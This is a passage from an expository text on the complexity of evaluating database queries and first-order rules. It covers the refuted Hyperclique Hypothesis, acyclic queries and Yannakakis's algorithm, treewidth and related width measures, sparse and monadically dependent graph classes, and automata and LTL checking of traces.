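The Hyperclique Hypothesis mattered most for databases whose tables have three or more columns. Suppose a company has thrown away its log but kept four summaries of it:

| Table | Rows |
|---|---|
| Used (agent, tool, file) | (A, shell, notes), (B, shell, notes) |
| Active (agent, tool, day) | (A, shell, Monday), (B, shell, Tuesday) |
| Touched (agent, file, day) | (A, notes, Monday), (B, notes, Monday) |
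| Applied (tool, file, day) | (shell, notes, Monday) |

An investigator asks whether some agent, tool, file and day fit all four:

$$\exists a\,\exists t\,\exists f\,\exists d\,(\text{Used}(a,t,f)\wedge\text{Active}(a,t,d)\wedge\text{Touched}(a,f,d)\wedge\text{Applied}(t,f,d))$$

The combination of Agent A, the shell, the notes and Monday fits. Agent B doesn't fit on Monday because B didn't use the shell that day, and doesn't fit on Tuesday because B didn't touch the notes.

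This is a Loomis–Whitney join with four variables. A Loomis–Whitney join on k variables has k tables, each containing every variable except one. For k = 3, it has the same form as the middleman query.

Suppose a join has k attributes and each table leaves out a different one. With 100 agents, 100 tools, 100 files and 100 days, k is 4, and if every combination occurs, each table has $m=100^3$ rows and the join has $100^4=m^{4/3}$ answers. In general, tables with m rows give at most $m^{k/(k-1)}$ answers, and algorithms can list them all in about that time. The open question was whether a program could be faster if the investigator only wanted a yes or no, or the number of answers. Stefan Mengel's *Lower Bounds for Conjunctive Query Evaluation* shows that it could not if the Hyperclique Hypothesis were true.

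A hypergraph is like a graph, but it joins points in groups of a fixed size h instead of in pairs. A k-hyperclique is a set of k points in which every h points form such a group. For h = 3 and k = 4, finding one is the investigator's question with the same list of triples in all four tables. In 2018, Andrea Lincoln, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams conjectured that when h is at least 3, no algorithm finds a k-hyperclique among n points in $n^{k-\varepsilon}$ steps for any ε > 0.

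Their main evidence was algebraic. If A, B, C and D hold a 1 for every row in the four tables and a 0 otherwise, the number of answers is

$$\sum_{x,y,z,w}A_{xyz}\,B_{xyw}\,C_{xzw}\,D_{yzw}$$

Any method that multiplies one combination of entries from each table, and then adds up the products, provably needs $n^4$ products. This rules out the standard approach to fast matrix multiplication, but not methods that combine two tables first.

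Fischer's algorithm does combine two first. It splits the ranges of y and z into q parts each, numbered i and j, which gives $q^2$ smaller sums. Let $U_{ij}$ be the contribution of A and B to one of these, and $V_{ij}$ the contribution of C and D. Then it applies the identity

$$\sum_{i,j}U_{ij}V_{ij}=\sum_{i,j}U_{ij}V_{ji}+\sum_{i<j}(U_{ij}-U_{ji})(V_{ij}-V_{ji})$$

In the first sum on the right, B and C now belong to the same part i, so the $q^2$ terms merge into q larger ones. The second sum has q(q − 1)/2 terms. For q = 10, the two sums have 55 terms in total instead of 100. The terms involve larger tables than before, but fast matrix multiplication handles them quickly enough that, after many rounds, the total running time is lower.

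Fischer refuted the hyperclique hypothesis for every h of 3 or more and every larger k, with an algorithm that came almost entirely from AI. Chan, Itakura and colleagues also used AI. Their paper, *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), gives an explicit running time of $n^{3.957}$ for k = 4 and h = 3. With 100 values per column, that is about 82 million steps instead of the 100 million for $n^4$, ignoring constant factors.

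Alman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force*, drew the consequence for databases. For every k of 4 or more, a program can answer the yes/no version of a Loomis–Whitney join, or count its answers, in $m^{k/(k-1)-\varepsilon}$ steps for some ε > 0. Their method also covers tables in which most combinations are missing. For k = 4, call a value busy if it appears in more than b rows:

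- Once the program fixes a value that is not busy, three of the tables shrink to at most b rows with two columns each. What remains is a middleman query, which takes about $b^{3/2}$ steps. Over all such values, this adds up to about $m\cdot b^{1/2}$ steps.
- At most about m/b values are busy, up to a constant factor. The hyperclique algorithm of Chan and colleagues handles them in about $(m/b)^{3.957}$ steps.

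The two running times are equal when b is about $m^{0.663}$, which makes the total about $m^{1.3317}$, compared with $m^{1.3333}$ before. On a million rows, that saves about 2 percent, ignoring constant factors. An investigator who wants the full list gains nothing, because the list can have $m^{4/3}$ rows.

Fischer lists first-order model checking among the many problems whose lower bounds rested on the Hyperclique Hypothesis, so faster algorithms for some kinds of rules may follow. Other bounds in database theory still stand because they rest on a much weaker assumption, that no algorithm finds hypercliques in time nearly proportional to the number of rows. Fischer notes that the new algorithms do not refute this assumption.

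## Specifications whose shape makes them cheap

The hard conjunctive queries discussed so far require a fact for every pair of variables. Most queries in practice connect far fewer pairs. Many of these take time nearly proportional to the size of the data, even when they are long, and a simple test can identify them from the query alone.

### Removing ears

Suppose an investigator asks whether some agent used a tool that opened a file that went to an outside server:

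$$\exists a\,\exists t\,\exists f\,\exists s\,(\text{Used}(a,t)\wedge\text{Opened}(t,f)\wedge\text{SentTo}(f,s)\wedge\text{Outside}(s))$$

The hypergraph of a query has a point for each variable and, for each fact, a group containing the points for that fact's variables. A fact is an ear if a single other fact contains every variable that the ear shares with the rest of the query. The test for acyclicity removes an ear, draws a line from it to that other fact, and repeats. The query is acyclic if only one fact is left at the end, and cyclic if the test runs out of ears before then. The order of removal does not affect the answer.

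Here Outside(s) is an ear because it shares only s with the rest of the query, and SentTo(f, s) contains s. After Outside is removed, SentTo is an ear because it shares only f with the rest, and Opened(t, f) contains f. After SentTo is removed, Opened is an ear because it shares only t with Used(a, t). Removing Opened leaves only Used, so the query is acyclic.

*Hypertree Decompositions and Tractable Queries* (Gottlob, Leone and Scarcello, 2002) defines a join tree as a tree whose nodes are the atoms of the query, arranged so that if two atoms share a variable, every atom on the path between them also contains it. A query is acyclic exactly when it has a join tree, and an algorithm can find one in linear time.

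The middleman query, with the facts Paid(x, y), Paid(y, z) and Paid(x, z), has no ear. Paid(x, y) shares x with one fact and y with the other, and neither contains both. *Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Queries* (Durand, 2020) shows by example that adding a fact can fix this. If the query also requires Invoice(x, y, z), every payment becomes an ear, because the invoice contains all three variables. A program can then go through the invoices and look up three payments for each.

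The download-run-delete pattern is acyclic too, because each of its facts concerns only x and y or only y and z. The one-hour deadline adds a fact about x and z, which completes a triangle and makes the pattern cyclic.

### One pass up the tree

Mihalis Yannakakis published an algorithm for acyclic queries in 1981. It relies on semijoins. A semijoin of one table with another keeps the rows of the first table that match some row of the second and deletes the others. The algorithm picks one fact as the top of the join tree and works upwards from the bottom. With Used at the top, the investigator's query runs like this:

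| Fact | Rows at the start | Rows after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Used(a, t) | (A, shell), (B, browser), (C, editor) | (A, shell) |
| Opened(t, f) | (shell, notes), (shell, plan), (browser, notes), (editor, budget) | (shell, plan) |
| SentTo(f, s) | (notes, s1), (plan, s2), (budget, s1) | (plan, s2) |
| Outside(s) | s2, s3 | s2, s3 |

SentTo keeps only the row whose server is in Outside. Opened then keeps only the row whose file is still in SentTo, and Used keeps only the row whose tool is still in Opened. The top table still has a row, so the answer is yes.

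After the pass, every remaining row extends to values that satisfy all the facts below it. This is trivial at the bottom of the tree, where there are no facts below. Higher up, a row remains only if it has a match in the table of each fact directly below. Matches from different branches cannot conflict, because any variable that two branches share also appears in the fact above them.

Each semijoin sorts two tables and reads through them once. Processing a chain of 100 tables with a million rows each takes a few seconds at a billion steps a second. Semijoins can only shrink the tables, so they avoid the huge intermediate tables that ordinary joins can produce.

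Semijoins are not enough for cyclic queries. Suppose Ann paid Bob, Bob paid Cat, Cat paid Dan and Dan paid Ann. For the middleman query, every row has a match in each of the other two facts, so semijoins delete nothing. But nobody paid the same account both directly and through a middleman, so the correct answer is no.

Probably only acyclic queries can be checked in linear time. According to Durand, a cyclic query whose facts all use different tables has no linear-time algorithm if finding hypercliques takes more than linear time in the number of rows. This is the weaker assumption, which was not refuted in November 2026.

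### Lists and real systems

To list the answers, the program needs a second pass, from the top down, that deletes the rows that fit into no answer. It can then combine the tables without building partial answers that cannot be completed.

The wait between answers depends on which variables the user requests. Durand gives a test that adds a fact containing all the requested variables and checks whether the query is still acyclic. If it is, the program can prepare in linear time and then produce each answer after a wait that doesn't depend on the size of the data. A query that lists agents and the files they reached through some tool fails the test, because a fact containing a and f forms a triangle with Used(a, t) and Opened(t, f). Producing this list amounts to multiplying two tables of zeros and ones. A constant wait after linear preparation would let the program multiply two such n-by-n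 tables in about $n^2$ steps, which nobody knows how to do.

Koutris, Vansummeren and colleagues (2026) report in *Database Theory in Action* that no mainstream database system uses Yannakakis's algorithm, despite its guarantees. The semijoins take time even when there is little to delete. In one set of experiments, the algorithm helped with the slowest queries but took 2.4 times as long as ordinary joins on average.

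Newer versions avoid much of this overhead. TreeTracker Join runs an ordinary join, but when a lookup fails, it goes back and deletes the row that led to the failure. It provably never does more work than the ordinary join it modifies. Another version, built into the database system DuckDB, replaces exact semijoins with Bloom filters, which are compact summaries of a table that may let a useless row through but never remove a useful one.

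The choice of join tree also affects how much of the work can run in parallel. In a chain of 101 facts, a tree with its top at one end needs 100 semijoins in a row, but with the top in the middle, two computers can each do 50 at the same time. *Algorithms for Optimizing Acyclic Queries* (Luo, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build the shallowest tree for queries that meet a stricter definition of acyclic.

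### Queries that are nearly acyclic

Suppose an auditor asks whether money went round a circle of ten accounts:

$$\exists x_1\cdots\exists x_{10}\,(\text{Paid}(x_1,x_2)\wedge\text{Paid}(x_2,x_3)\wedge\cdots\wedge\text{Paid}(x_9,x_{10})\wedge\text{Paid}(x_{10},x_1))$$

No fact is an ear, but a program can still work along a tree if it handles three variables at a time. It puts the variables into overlapping bags: $\{x_1,x_2,x_3\}$, $\{x_1,x_3,x_4\}$ and so on up to $\{x_1,x_9,x_{10}\}$. These eight bags, arranged in a row, are a tree decomposition of the query. In general, a tree decomposition is a tree of bags that meets two conditions:

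- For every fact, some bag contains all its variables.
- For every variable, the bags that contain it form a connected part of the tree.

The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one. The treewidth of a query, w, is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. For each bag, the program lists every combination of values that satisfies the facts inside the bag, at most $n^{w+1}$ combinations for n elements. It then treats these lists as the tables of an acyclic query and runs Yannakakis's algorithm. Marx credits Eugene Freuder with the bound of about $v\cdot n^{w+1}$ steps for v variables.

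The circle has treewidth 2, so with 1,000 accounts its eight bags take about eight billion steps, or eight seconds at a billion steps per second. A query for ten accounts that all paid one another also has ten variables, but its treewidth is 9 because any tree decomposition of a clique has a bag that contains the whole clique. The bound is then $1{,}000^{10}=10^{30}$ steps, or 32 trillion years at the same speed.

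Low treewidth also helps with bottom-up evaluation. Moving quantifiers inward and reusing variables turns any query of treewidth w into an equivalent one in which no subformula has more than w + 1 free variables.

Treewidth can overstate a query's difficulty when tables have many columns. A query with a single fact about ten variables has treewidth 9, but it is true whenever the table has a row. Gottlob and colleagues therefore count facts instead of variables. In a hypertree decomposition, each bag has a list of facts that together contain all its variables, and the width is the length of the longest list. If the width is k and every table has at most m rows, joining the facts in each list gives at most $m^k$ rows per bag, and after these joins the query is acyclic.

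| Query with ten variables | Treewidth | Hypertree width |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1 |
| One fact about all ten | 9 | 1 |
| Circle | 2 | 2 |
| Clique | 9 | 5 |

Acyclic queries are exactly those of hypertree width 1. A query that asks whether some student takes a course taught by one of their parents, using the relations Enrolled(student, course, date), Teaches(parent, course, year) and Parent(parent, student), has width 2. Joining the first two tables on course produces rows that contain every variable, and the program can look up each row's parent and student in the third.

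An earlier measure, query width, also counted facts, but Gottlob and colleagues proved that deciding whether a query has query width at most 4 is NP-complete. Hypertree width is never larger than query width and is sometimes smaller. A further technical condition in its definition lets a computer find a decomposition of any fixed width in polynomial time, if one exists.

### Treewidth as the dividing line

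For tables with a bounded number of columns, bounded treewidth is probably the only property of the graph that makes queries easy. The graph of a query has a point for each variable and a line between two variables that share a fact. Grohe and colleagues proved that if FPT differs from W[1], the following statements are equivalent for any class C of graphs:

1. A computer can evaluate all conjunctive queries with graphs in C in polynomial time, counting both query and data as input.
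2. Evaluating these queries is fixed-parameter tractable.
3. Some constant is at least as large as the treewidth of every graph in C.

It is surprising that the first two statements coincide, because fixed-parameter tractability is a weaker demand than polynomial time.

The hardness proof uses grids. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that deleting and merging vertices in graphs of unbounded treewidth can produce arbitrarily large grids. A grid-shaped query can search for a clique of size k. Each of its k rows carries one vertex of the data graph, which stays the same along the row. Each column stands for a pair of rows and carries one edge of the data graph, which stays the same down the column. Where a row and a column meet, the data allow only combinations in which the vertex is an endpoint of the edge exactly when the row belongs to the column's pair. The query is then true exactly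 when the data graph has a clique of size k.

Each variable in a grid has at most four neighbours, so a query can be hard even if each of its variables appears in only a few facts.

Assuming P ≠ NP would not be enough to prove this theorem. Marx explains why with queries whose graphs consist of a clique of k points and a separate path of $2^k$ points. The path makes the query so long that k is at most the logarithm of the input length N. Trying every choice for the clique therefore takes about $N^{\log N}$ steps, which is much faster than anyone expects for an NP-hard problem. But a polynomial-time algorithm for these queries would make clique fixed-parameter tractable.

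It is less clear how fast the exponent must grow. Marx had proved from ETH that for every class of unbounded treewidth, the exponent grows at least almost in proportion to w, but ETH has since been refuted, so the proof no longer supports that bound. For queries that may be as long as the data, there is still a conditional bound. Marx shows that an algorithm taking $v^c\cdot n^{w-\varepsilon}$ steps, for any w of at least 3 and constants c and ε > 0, would also speed up the covering problem of the auditor with k approvals, and so refute the assumption about long clauses, which is still open.

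### Cores

Some queries have a large treewidth only because they contain redundant variables. One such query has a variable for each square of a ten-by-ten chessboard and a fact Paid(x, y) for each black square x and adjacent white square y. It has 100 variables, 180 facts and treewidth 10. Like the query about three senders and three recipients, though, it is equivalent to the single fact Paid(x, y), which has treewidth 1.

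This smallest equivalent query is called the core, and Chandra and Merlin found it by merging variables. Chen and Mengel (2018), in *A Trichotomy in the Complexity of Counting Answers to Conjunctive Queries*, define it by treating the query as a database whose elements are the query's variables and whose rows are its facts. A homomorphism is a map from one database to another that sends every row of the first to a row of the second. A database is a core if no homomorphism maps it into a proper part of itself.

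Labels on the variables can prevent any merging. Grohe and colleagues labelled each square of a grid with one of two labels, such as "company" or "person", so that the only homomorphism from the grid to itself maps every square to itself. The labelled grid is therefore its own core, and evaluating such queries is as hard as finding cliques.

In 2007 Martin Grohe extended the dividing line from classes of graphs to arbitrary classes of queries. Assuming that FPT ≠ W[1] and that the number of columns in any table is bounded, a class of queries is tractable exactly when the cores of its queries have bounded treewidth. This again holds for both polynomial time and fixed-parameter tractability. Finding a core is NP-hard, but Chen and Mengel cite an algorithm by Víctor Dalmau, Phokion Kolaitis and Vardi that evaluates these queries in polynomial time without being given the core.

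Cores don't help with counting every way of filling in the variables, because a query and its core can have different numbers of answers. If Ann paid both Bob and Cat and there are no other payments, Paid(x, y) has two answers. The chessboard query has $2^{50}$, because each of the 50 white squares can be Bob or Cat. The treewidth of the query itself determines whether this kind of counting is easy or hard, under a similar assumption about counting cliques.

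### Tables with any number of columns

If tables can have any number of columns, even bounded hypertree width does not cover all the easy queries. *Tractable hypergraph properties for constraint satisfaction and conjunctive queries* (Marx, 2009) introduced a more general measure, submodular width, which is based on splitting the data into parts and using a different tree decomposition for each.

A circle of four payments shows how this helps:

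$$\text{Paid}(x_1,x_2)\wedge\text{Paid}(x_2,x_3)\wedge\text{Paid}(x_3,x_4)\wedge\text{Paid}(x_4,x_1)$$

Its hypertree width is 2, so with a million payments a bag could have $10^{12}$ rows. As with the middleman query, an account is busy if it appears in more than 1,000 payments. There are fewer than 2,000 busy accounts.

- If neither $x_2$ nor $x_4$ is busy, the program uses the bags $\{x_1,x_2,x_3\}$ and $\{x_1,x_3,x_4\}$. It fills the first by extending each payment into $x_2$ with the payments out of $x_2$, of which there are at most 1,000. It fills the second in the same way through $x_4$.
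- If $x_2$ or $x_4$ is busy, the program uses the bags $\{x_2,x_3,x_4\}$ and $\{x_1,x_2,x_4\}$. It fills each by combining the busy accounts with the payments between the other two variables.

This takes about ten billion steps, or ten seconds, where $10^{12}$ steps would take 17 minutes.

To define the measure, let b assign a number to every set of variables. Think of b(X) as the exponent e for which the variables in X have $m^e$ possible combinations of values. A fact has at most m rows, so b is at most 1 on the variables of any fact. Larger sets never get smaller numbers, the empty set gets 0, and b is submodular, which means that

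$$b(X)+b(Y)\ge b(X\cup Y)+b(X\cap Y)$$

The submodular width is the smallest number s such that, for every such b, some tree decomposition has b(B) ≤ s for all its bags B. The decomposition may depend on b, just as the choice of bags for the circle depended on which accounts were busy.

Marx proved that queries of bounded submodular width are fixed-parameter tractable. The proof gives an algorithm and does not depend on any unproven assumption.

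The opposite direction assumed ETH. Marx proved that if any class of unbounded submodular width were fixed-parameter tractable, 3-SAT would have a subexponential algorithm. Now that 3-SAT has one, the proof is no longer evidence that such classes are hard. Grohe's theorem still covers tables with a bounded number of columns, because it assumes only FPT ≠ W[1].

### "Not equal" and "less than"

A chain of payments through k accounts is acyclic and easy to find, but the chain may visit the same account repeatedly. If Ann and Bob paid each other, there is a chain of any length. An auditor who wants k different accounts has to add a "not equal" condition for every two variables:

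$$\exists x_1\cdots\exists x_k\,\Big(\text{Paid}(x_1,x_2)\wedge\cdots\wedge\text{Paid}(x_{k-1},x_k)\wedge\bigwedge_{i<j}x_i\neq x_j\Big)$$

Finding a path through k different accounts is the NP-complete Hamiltonian path problem when k is the total number of accounts, because the path must visit every account exactly once. However, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that evaluating acyclic queries with "not equal" conditions is fixed-parameter tractable with query size as the parameter, so it can still be efficient for short queries. They ignore the "not equal" conditions when testing whether a query is acyclic.

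Their algorithm uses colour-coding, a technique of Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick. The program gives each account one of k colours at random and searches for a chain whose accounts all have different colours, which ensures that no account repeats. For each account, it only has to store the sets of colours found on chains leading to that account, and there are at most $2^k$ such sets.

A chain of k different accounts gets k different colours with probability $k!/k^k$, which is more than $e^{-k}$. For k = 5 this is about 4 percent, so trying 120 random colourings will find an existing chain with 99 percent probability. On a million payments, the search takes about four billion steps, or four seconds. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also give a version without randomness, which tries a prepared list of colourings that is certain to include a suitable one.

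Durand describes a different method that removes the variables one at a time. If a value for z must differ from k other values, the program can keep any k + 1 candidates for z and discard the rest, because the conditions can exclude at most k of them. This doesn't work for "less than", since a single comparison can exclude almost every candidate.

For acyclic queries with comparisons, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved W[1]-hardness. Their proof hides a search for a clique in the order of the numbers. With n accounts numbered from 0 to n − 1, it gives every ordered pair of accounts (i, j) two codes, one for b = 0 and one for b = 1:

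$$[i,j,b]=(i+j)\,n^3+|i-j|\,n^2+b\,n+i$$

With ten accounts, [3,7,0] is 10403, [7,3,0] is 10407 and [3,7,1] is 10413. The sum and the difference determine which two accounts are involved, so codes for the same two accounts are close together. The only code with b = 0 strictly between [3,7,0] and [3,7,1] is [7,3,0].

The query has k separate chains, one for each member of the clique. Chain i goes through k pairs of accounts. The tables force every pair on the chain to start with the same account, $v_i$, and the two accounts in each pair to be joined by a line. (For convenience, every account also has a line to itself.) For every i < j, two comparisons require the code of the i-th pair on chain j to lie between the two codes of the j-th pair on chain i. These pairs must then be $(v_j,v_i)$ and $(v_i,v_j)$ respectively, so a line joins $v_i$ and $v_j$. The query is acyclic if the comparisons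 are ignored, but with them it is true exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

These comparisons connect chains that have no variable in common. One comparison between neighbouring facts in the join tree does not prevent fast evaluation. Suppose the log stores the actor, object and time of each download, run and deletion in three tables. A program can find the download-run-delete pattern by noting the latest deletion for each actor and object, keeping only the runs before it, noting the latest of those runs, and looking for an earlier download. On a million entries this takes a fraction of a second, mostly for sorting, whereas bottom-up evaluation over pairs of entries took 33 minutes.

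## Objects whose shape makes them cheap, and the case of a single trace

Restricting the data can help as much as restricting the rule. On some kinds of structure, including sparse networks and plain sequences of events, checking any first-order rule is fixed-parameter tractable, no matter how its facts connect the variables or how often it switches between "some" and "every".

### Rules about neighbourhoods

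In a graph of payments, each account is a point, and a line joins any two accounts that exchanged payments. *Algorithmic Meta-Theorems* (Kreutzer, 2009) defines the r-neighbourhood of a point as the set of all points at most r lines away. If no account exchanged payments with more than three others, a 1-neighbourhood has at most 4 accounts, a 2-neighbourhood at most 10 and a 3-neighbourhood at most 22, however many accounts the graph has.

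Suppose an auditor asks whether there are five accounts that each belong to a triangle of payments, with every two of the five more than two lines apart. Five nested loops would again take trillions of years, but if no account has more than three partners, a program can do this instead:

1. Mark every account that belongs to a triangle. Each account has at most three pairs of partners to look up.
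2. Pick any marked account, cross out everything at most two lines away from it, pick another marked account from the rest, and so on. If this produces five accounts, the answer is yes.
3. If the marked accounts run out sooner, there were at most four picks, and every marked account is within two lines of one of them. That leaves at most 40 marked accounts, so the program can try all 658,008 sets of five.

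Only the marking and the search for the next marked account depend on the number of accounts, and both take linear time.

Haim Gaifman proved in 1982 that every first-order rule is equivalent to a combination of questions like the auditor's, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each question is whether there are m elements, every two of them more than 2r lines apart, whose r-neighbourhoods all meet some condition. The program can therefore check any first-order rule this way, although Gaifman's version of a rule can be enormously longer than the original. Detlef Seese proved the linear bound in 1996. *Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems* gives it as $f(\Delta,k)\cdot n$, where Δ is the largest number of lines at any point and k is the length of the rule.

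Locality also prevents any first-order formula from following a chain of copies of arbitrary length. Adding that ability makes fast checking unlikely. According to *Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems*, model checking is AW[\*]-hard even for a very restricted logic that can follow chains, and even on planar graphs with at most three edges at each vertex.

### How dense the data may be

Few real networks have a small limit on the number of lines at a point. A payment processor may deal with every account in the country, and then the 2-neighbourhood of any account is the whole graph. But such a network can still be sparse overall.

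The most general notion of a sparse class of graphs allows such hubs. A class is nowhere dense if, for every r, there is a limit on the size of the cliques that its graphs contain with up to r extra points inserted on each line. *Flip-packability* (2026) lists planar graphs, graphs of bounded treewidth and graphs of bounded degree among the examples. Grohe, Kreutzer and Siebertz (2013) proved in *Deciding first-order properties of nowhere dense graphs* that, for every ε > 0, an algorithm can check first-order rules of length k on any such class in time $f(k)\cdot n^{1+\varepsilon}$.

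Their algorithm handles a hub by removing it. It labels the accounts that dealt with the payment processor, deletes the processor, and rewrites the rule to mention the label instead. Then it moves to a neighbourhood in what is left and removes another point. In a nowhere dense class, nothing is left to search after a limited number of rounds, and that limit does not depend on n.

If a class of graphs is closed under deleting vertices and edges, nowhere density is also necessary for fixed-parameter tractability, assuming that FPT differs from AW[\*]. If such a class is not nowhere dense, it contains subdivided cliques of every size, and deleting edges from these gives a subdivided version of any graph. A formula can then follow short paths where it would have followed single edges.

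Rules are also easy to check on some dense graphs. One example is the graph that joins any two log entries less than an hour apart. On a busy day each entry is joined to thousands of others, but the lines depend only on where the entries fall on a timeline. To cover such cases, theorists look at which graphs a class can encode. An encoding takes a graph from the class, colours its points with a fixed number of colours, uses a fixed first-order formula φ(x, y) to decide which pairs are joined in a new graph, and deletes any points that aren't needed. A class is monadically independent if some choice of formula and number of colours produces every graph in this way, and monadically dependent otherwise. The class of one-hour graphs is monadically dependent, and so is every nowhere dense class.

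For about a decade, researchers conjectured that monadic dependence is the exact limit of tractability for graph classes closed under deleting points. Jan Dreier, Nikolas Mählmann and Szymon Toruńczyk proved in 2024 that model checking is AW[\*]-hard beyond this limit. In November 2026 the same three proved the other half in *First-Order Model Checking on Monadically Dependent Graph Classes*, which gives one algorithm that checks any first-order rule on any monadically dependent class in time proportional to $n^{3+\varepsilon}$, with a factor that depends on the class, the rule and ε. They also wrote the proof in Lean.

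The algorithm starts with every point in its own group. At each step, it either merges two groups or decides all the undecided pairs between two groups at once, joining every such pair with a line or joining none. It stops when the graph is finished. Dreier, Mählmann and colleagues (2026), in *Monadically Dependent Graph Classes Have Almost Bounded Merge-Width*, show how to choose the steps so that, at any time, short paths of decided pairs from any point reach only a few groups. The number of groups reached can grow with n, but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

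That growth was a problem for the older algorithms, which keep a list for each point of the short formulas true of it. The number of possible lists is a tower of exponentials in the number of nearby groups, so even slow growth is fatal. Dreier and colleagues got round this by counting only the lists that really occur. For a set U of 20 accounts, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, different sets of partners that an outside account could have in U. In a monadically dependent class at most about $20^d$ of them occur, for some d that depends only on the class, and Dreier and colleagues proved a similar bound for longer formulas. (GPT-6 found a gap in their draft, and then a slightly weaker bound that was enough for them to close it.)

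The theorem settles where the boundary lies, but it does not give a practical method. On a million points, $n^3$ steps take about 32 years at a billion steps per second, ignoring the other factors in the running time. The factor that depends on the rule need not be computable, so the theorem gives a weaker form of fixed-parameter tractability than the usual one. It also covers only tables with one or two columns.

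### Reading a string once

Locality doesn't help with a log if rules can mention the order of events, because Before relates every entry to every other, making the whole log a single 1-neighbourhood. But the order is very regular, which makes up for the lack of locality.

Suppose each entry of a trace has one of a fixed set of labels, such as "download" or "run", and rules can mention only the labels and the order of the entries. The trace is then a string. Dawar's *Logic and Complexity* represents a string as a structure with one table for the order and one for each label. Any first-order rule about a string can be turned into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the string once from left to right and changes state at each entry.

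For "a download, later a run, later a deletion", four states are enough. The automaton starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 at the first download, to state 2 at the next run and to state 3 at the next deletion. The rule is true if it ends in state 3. A million entries take a millisecond. (This version ignores who acted and on which object.)

Julius Richard Büchi and others found the translation around 1960. It works up from the smallest parts of the rule:

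- For a fact such as "x comes before y", it builds a small automaton that reads a string with marks at the positions of x and y.
- For "and" and "or", it runs two automata side by side, which multiplies their numbers of states.
- For "not", it swaps the states that mean "true" with those that mean "false".
- For "some x", it erases the mark for x. The automaton then has to guess where the mark was, so it could be in several states at once.

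Swapping accepting and non-accepting states works only for a deterministic automaton. Before a "not", the translation therefore builds a deterministic automaton that tracks the set of states the old one could be in. If the old one has $m$ states, the new one can have $2^m$. "Every x" is the same as "not some x not", so each switch between "some" and "every" can increase the number of states exponentially again. Four states can become 16, then 65,536, then $2^{65536}$, a number with 19,729 digits.

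As *On the Parameterized Intractability of Monadic Second-Order Logic* (2012) points out, the time needed to build the automaton depends only on the rule. The automaton then reads the string in linear time, so the total time is $f(k)\cdot n$. The method also covers monadic second-order logic, in which a rule can quantify over sets of entries as well as single entries. Bruno Courcelle extended it in 1990 to graphs of bounded treewidth.

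### Why the tower stays

A function is elementary if a tower of exponentials of some fixed height bounds it. The function f for automata is not elementary, because the height of its tower grows with the length of the rule. Frick and Grohe (2002), in *The complexity of first-order and monadic second-order logic revisited*, proved that if P differs from NP, no algorithm checks monadic second-order rules on strings in time f(k) times a fixed power of n for any elementary f. The same is true for first-order rules if FPT differs from W[1], as Grohe states in the slides of a talk with the same title. Neither result assumes ETH, so both still stand.

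The proof depends on a way of writing numbers in a string so that a very short rule can tell whether two of them are equal. In ordinary binary, 21 is 10101, and a rule that compares two numbers of up to ℓ digits has a length roughly proportional to ℓ. Frick and Grohe put an address in front of each digit, counting from the right:

$$0{:}1\quad 1{:}0\quad 10{:}1\quad 11{:}0\quad 100{:}1$$

Two numbers in this form are equal if they have the same digit at every address. The rule only has to compare addresses, which are much smaller numbers, instead of counting along the digits. The addresses can themselves be written in this form, and so on. Each new level adds a fixed number of symbols to the rule but raises the largest number it can handle from $N$ to about $2^N$. If a rule can compare numbers up to 16, one more level raises the limit to 65,536, and a second raises it to $2^{65536}$.

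A 3-SAT formula can be written as a string, with a number in this form for each variable in each clause and a list of all the variables at the end. A monadic second-order rule can then express "some set of entries in the final list makes every clause true". The rule only has to recognize when a number in a clause matches a number in the list, so it can be extremely short compared with the formula. If f were a tower of height h, Frick and Grohe could use enough levels to make the length of the rule about the logarithm, applied h + 1 times, of the length of the formula. The logarithms would cancel the tower, so the check would take polynomial time and P would equal NP.

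A first-order formula can't quantify over sets of variables, but it can quantify over k vertices of a graph encoded as a string. A fast algorithm for checking first-order formulas on strings would therefore give an FPT algorithm for checking them on all graphs.

The bound holds even for very simple data. *Model Checking Lower Bounds for Simple Graphs* (2013) extends it from two-letter strings to threshold graphs, which are built one point at a time by joining each new point either to all earlier points or to none. For strings, the bound depends on rules being able to say that one entry comes before another. If rules can mention only the next entry, a string is a graph with at most two lines at each point, and Grohe gives a running time of $2^{2^{O(k)}}\cdot n$ for such structures.

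The tower is a worst case over all rules of a given length. The rule about a download, a run and a deletion has three quantifiers but needs only four states.

### Linear temporal logic

Engineers mostly avoid the tower by writing their rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. LTL has no variables. Each formula is true or false at each entry of the trace. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) builds formulas from labels with "not", "and" and two operators:

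- X φ ("next") is true at an entry if there is a next entry and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at an entry if ψ is true there or at some later entry, and φ is true at every entry from this one until then.

Two common abbreviations are F φ ("eventually"), which means that φ is true now or later, and G φ ("always"), which means that φ is true from now on.

Suppose that after every download there must be a scan, and nothing may run before it:

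$$G\,\big(\text{download}\rightarrow(\neg\,\text{run}\;U\;\text{scan})\big)$$

A program can check this by working backwards from the last entry and noting which parts of the formula are true at each one. "Until" looks as if it needs a search through the rest of the trace, but it doesn't, because

$$\varphi\,U\,\psi\;\equiv\;\psi\vee(\varphi\wedge X(\varphi\,U\,\psi))$$

The program has already worked out the value of φ U ψ at the next entry, so one step is enough. Here is the result for a trace of six entries:

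| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | download | open | scan | run | download | run |
| ¬run | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| ¬run U scan | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| download → (¬run U scan) | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| G (download → (¬run U scan)) | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The rule is false at entry 1, so the trace violates it. The fifth row shows that the download at entry 5 causes the violation.

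Checking takes one step for each part of the formula at each entry of the trace. A trace of 1,000,000 events and a formula with 20 parts therefore take 20 million steps, or a fiftieth of a second at a billion steps per second. This is the bottom-up evaluation described earlier, except that every table has a single column. It also needs less memory, because the values at one entry depend only on that entry and the next, so the program can discard the rest.

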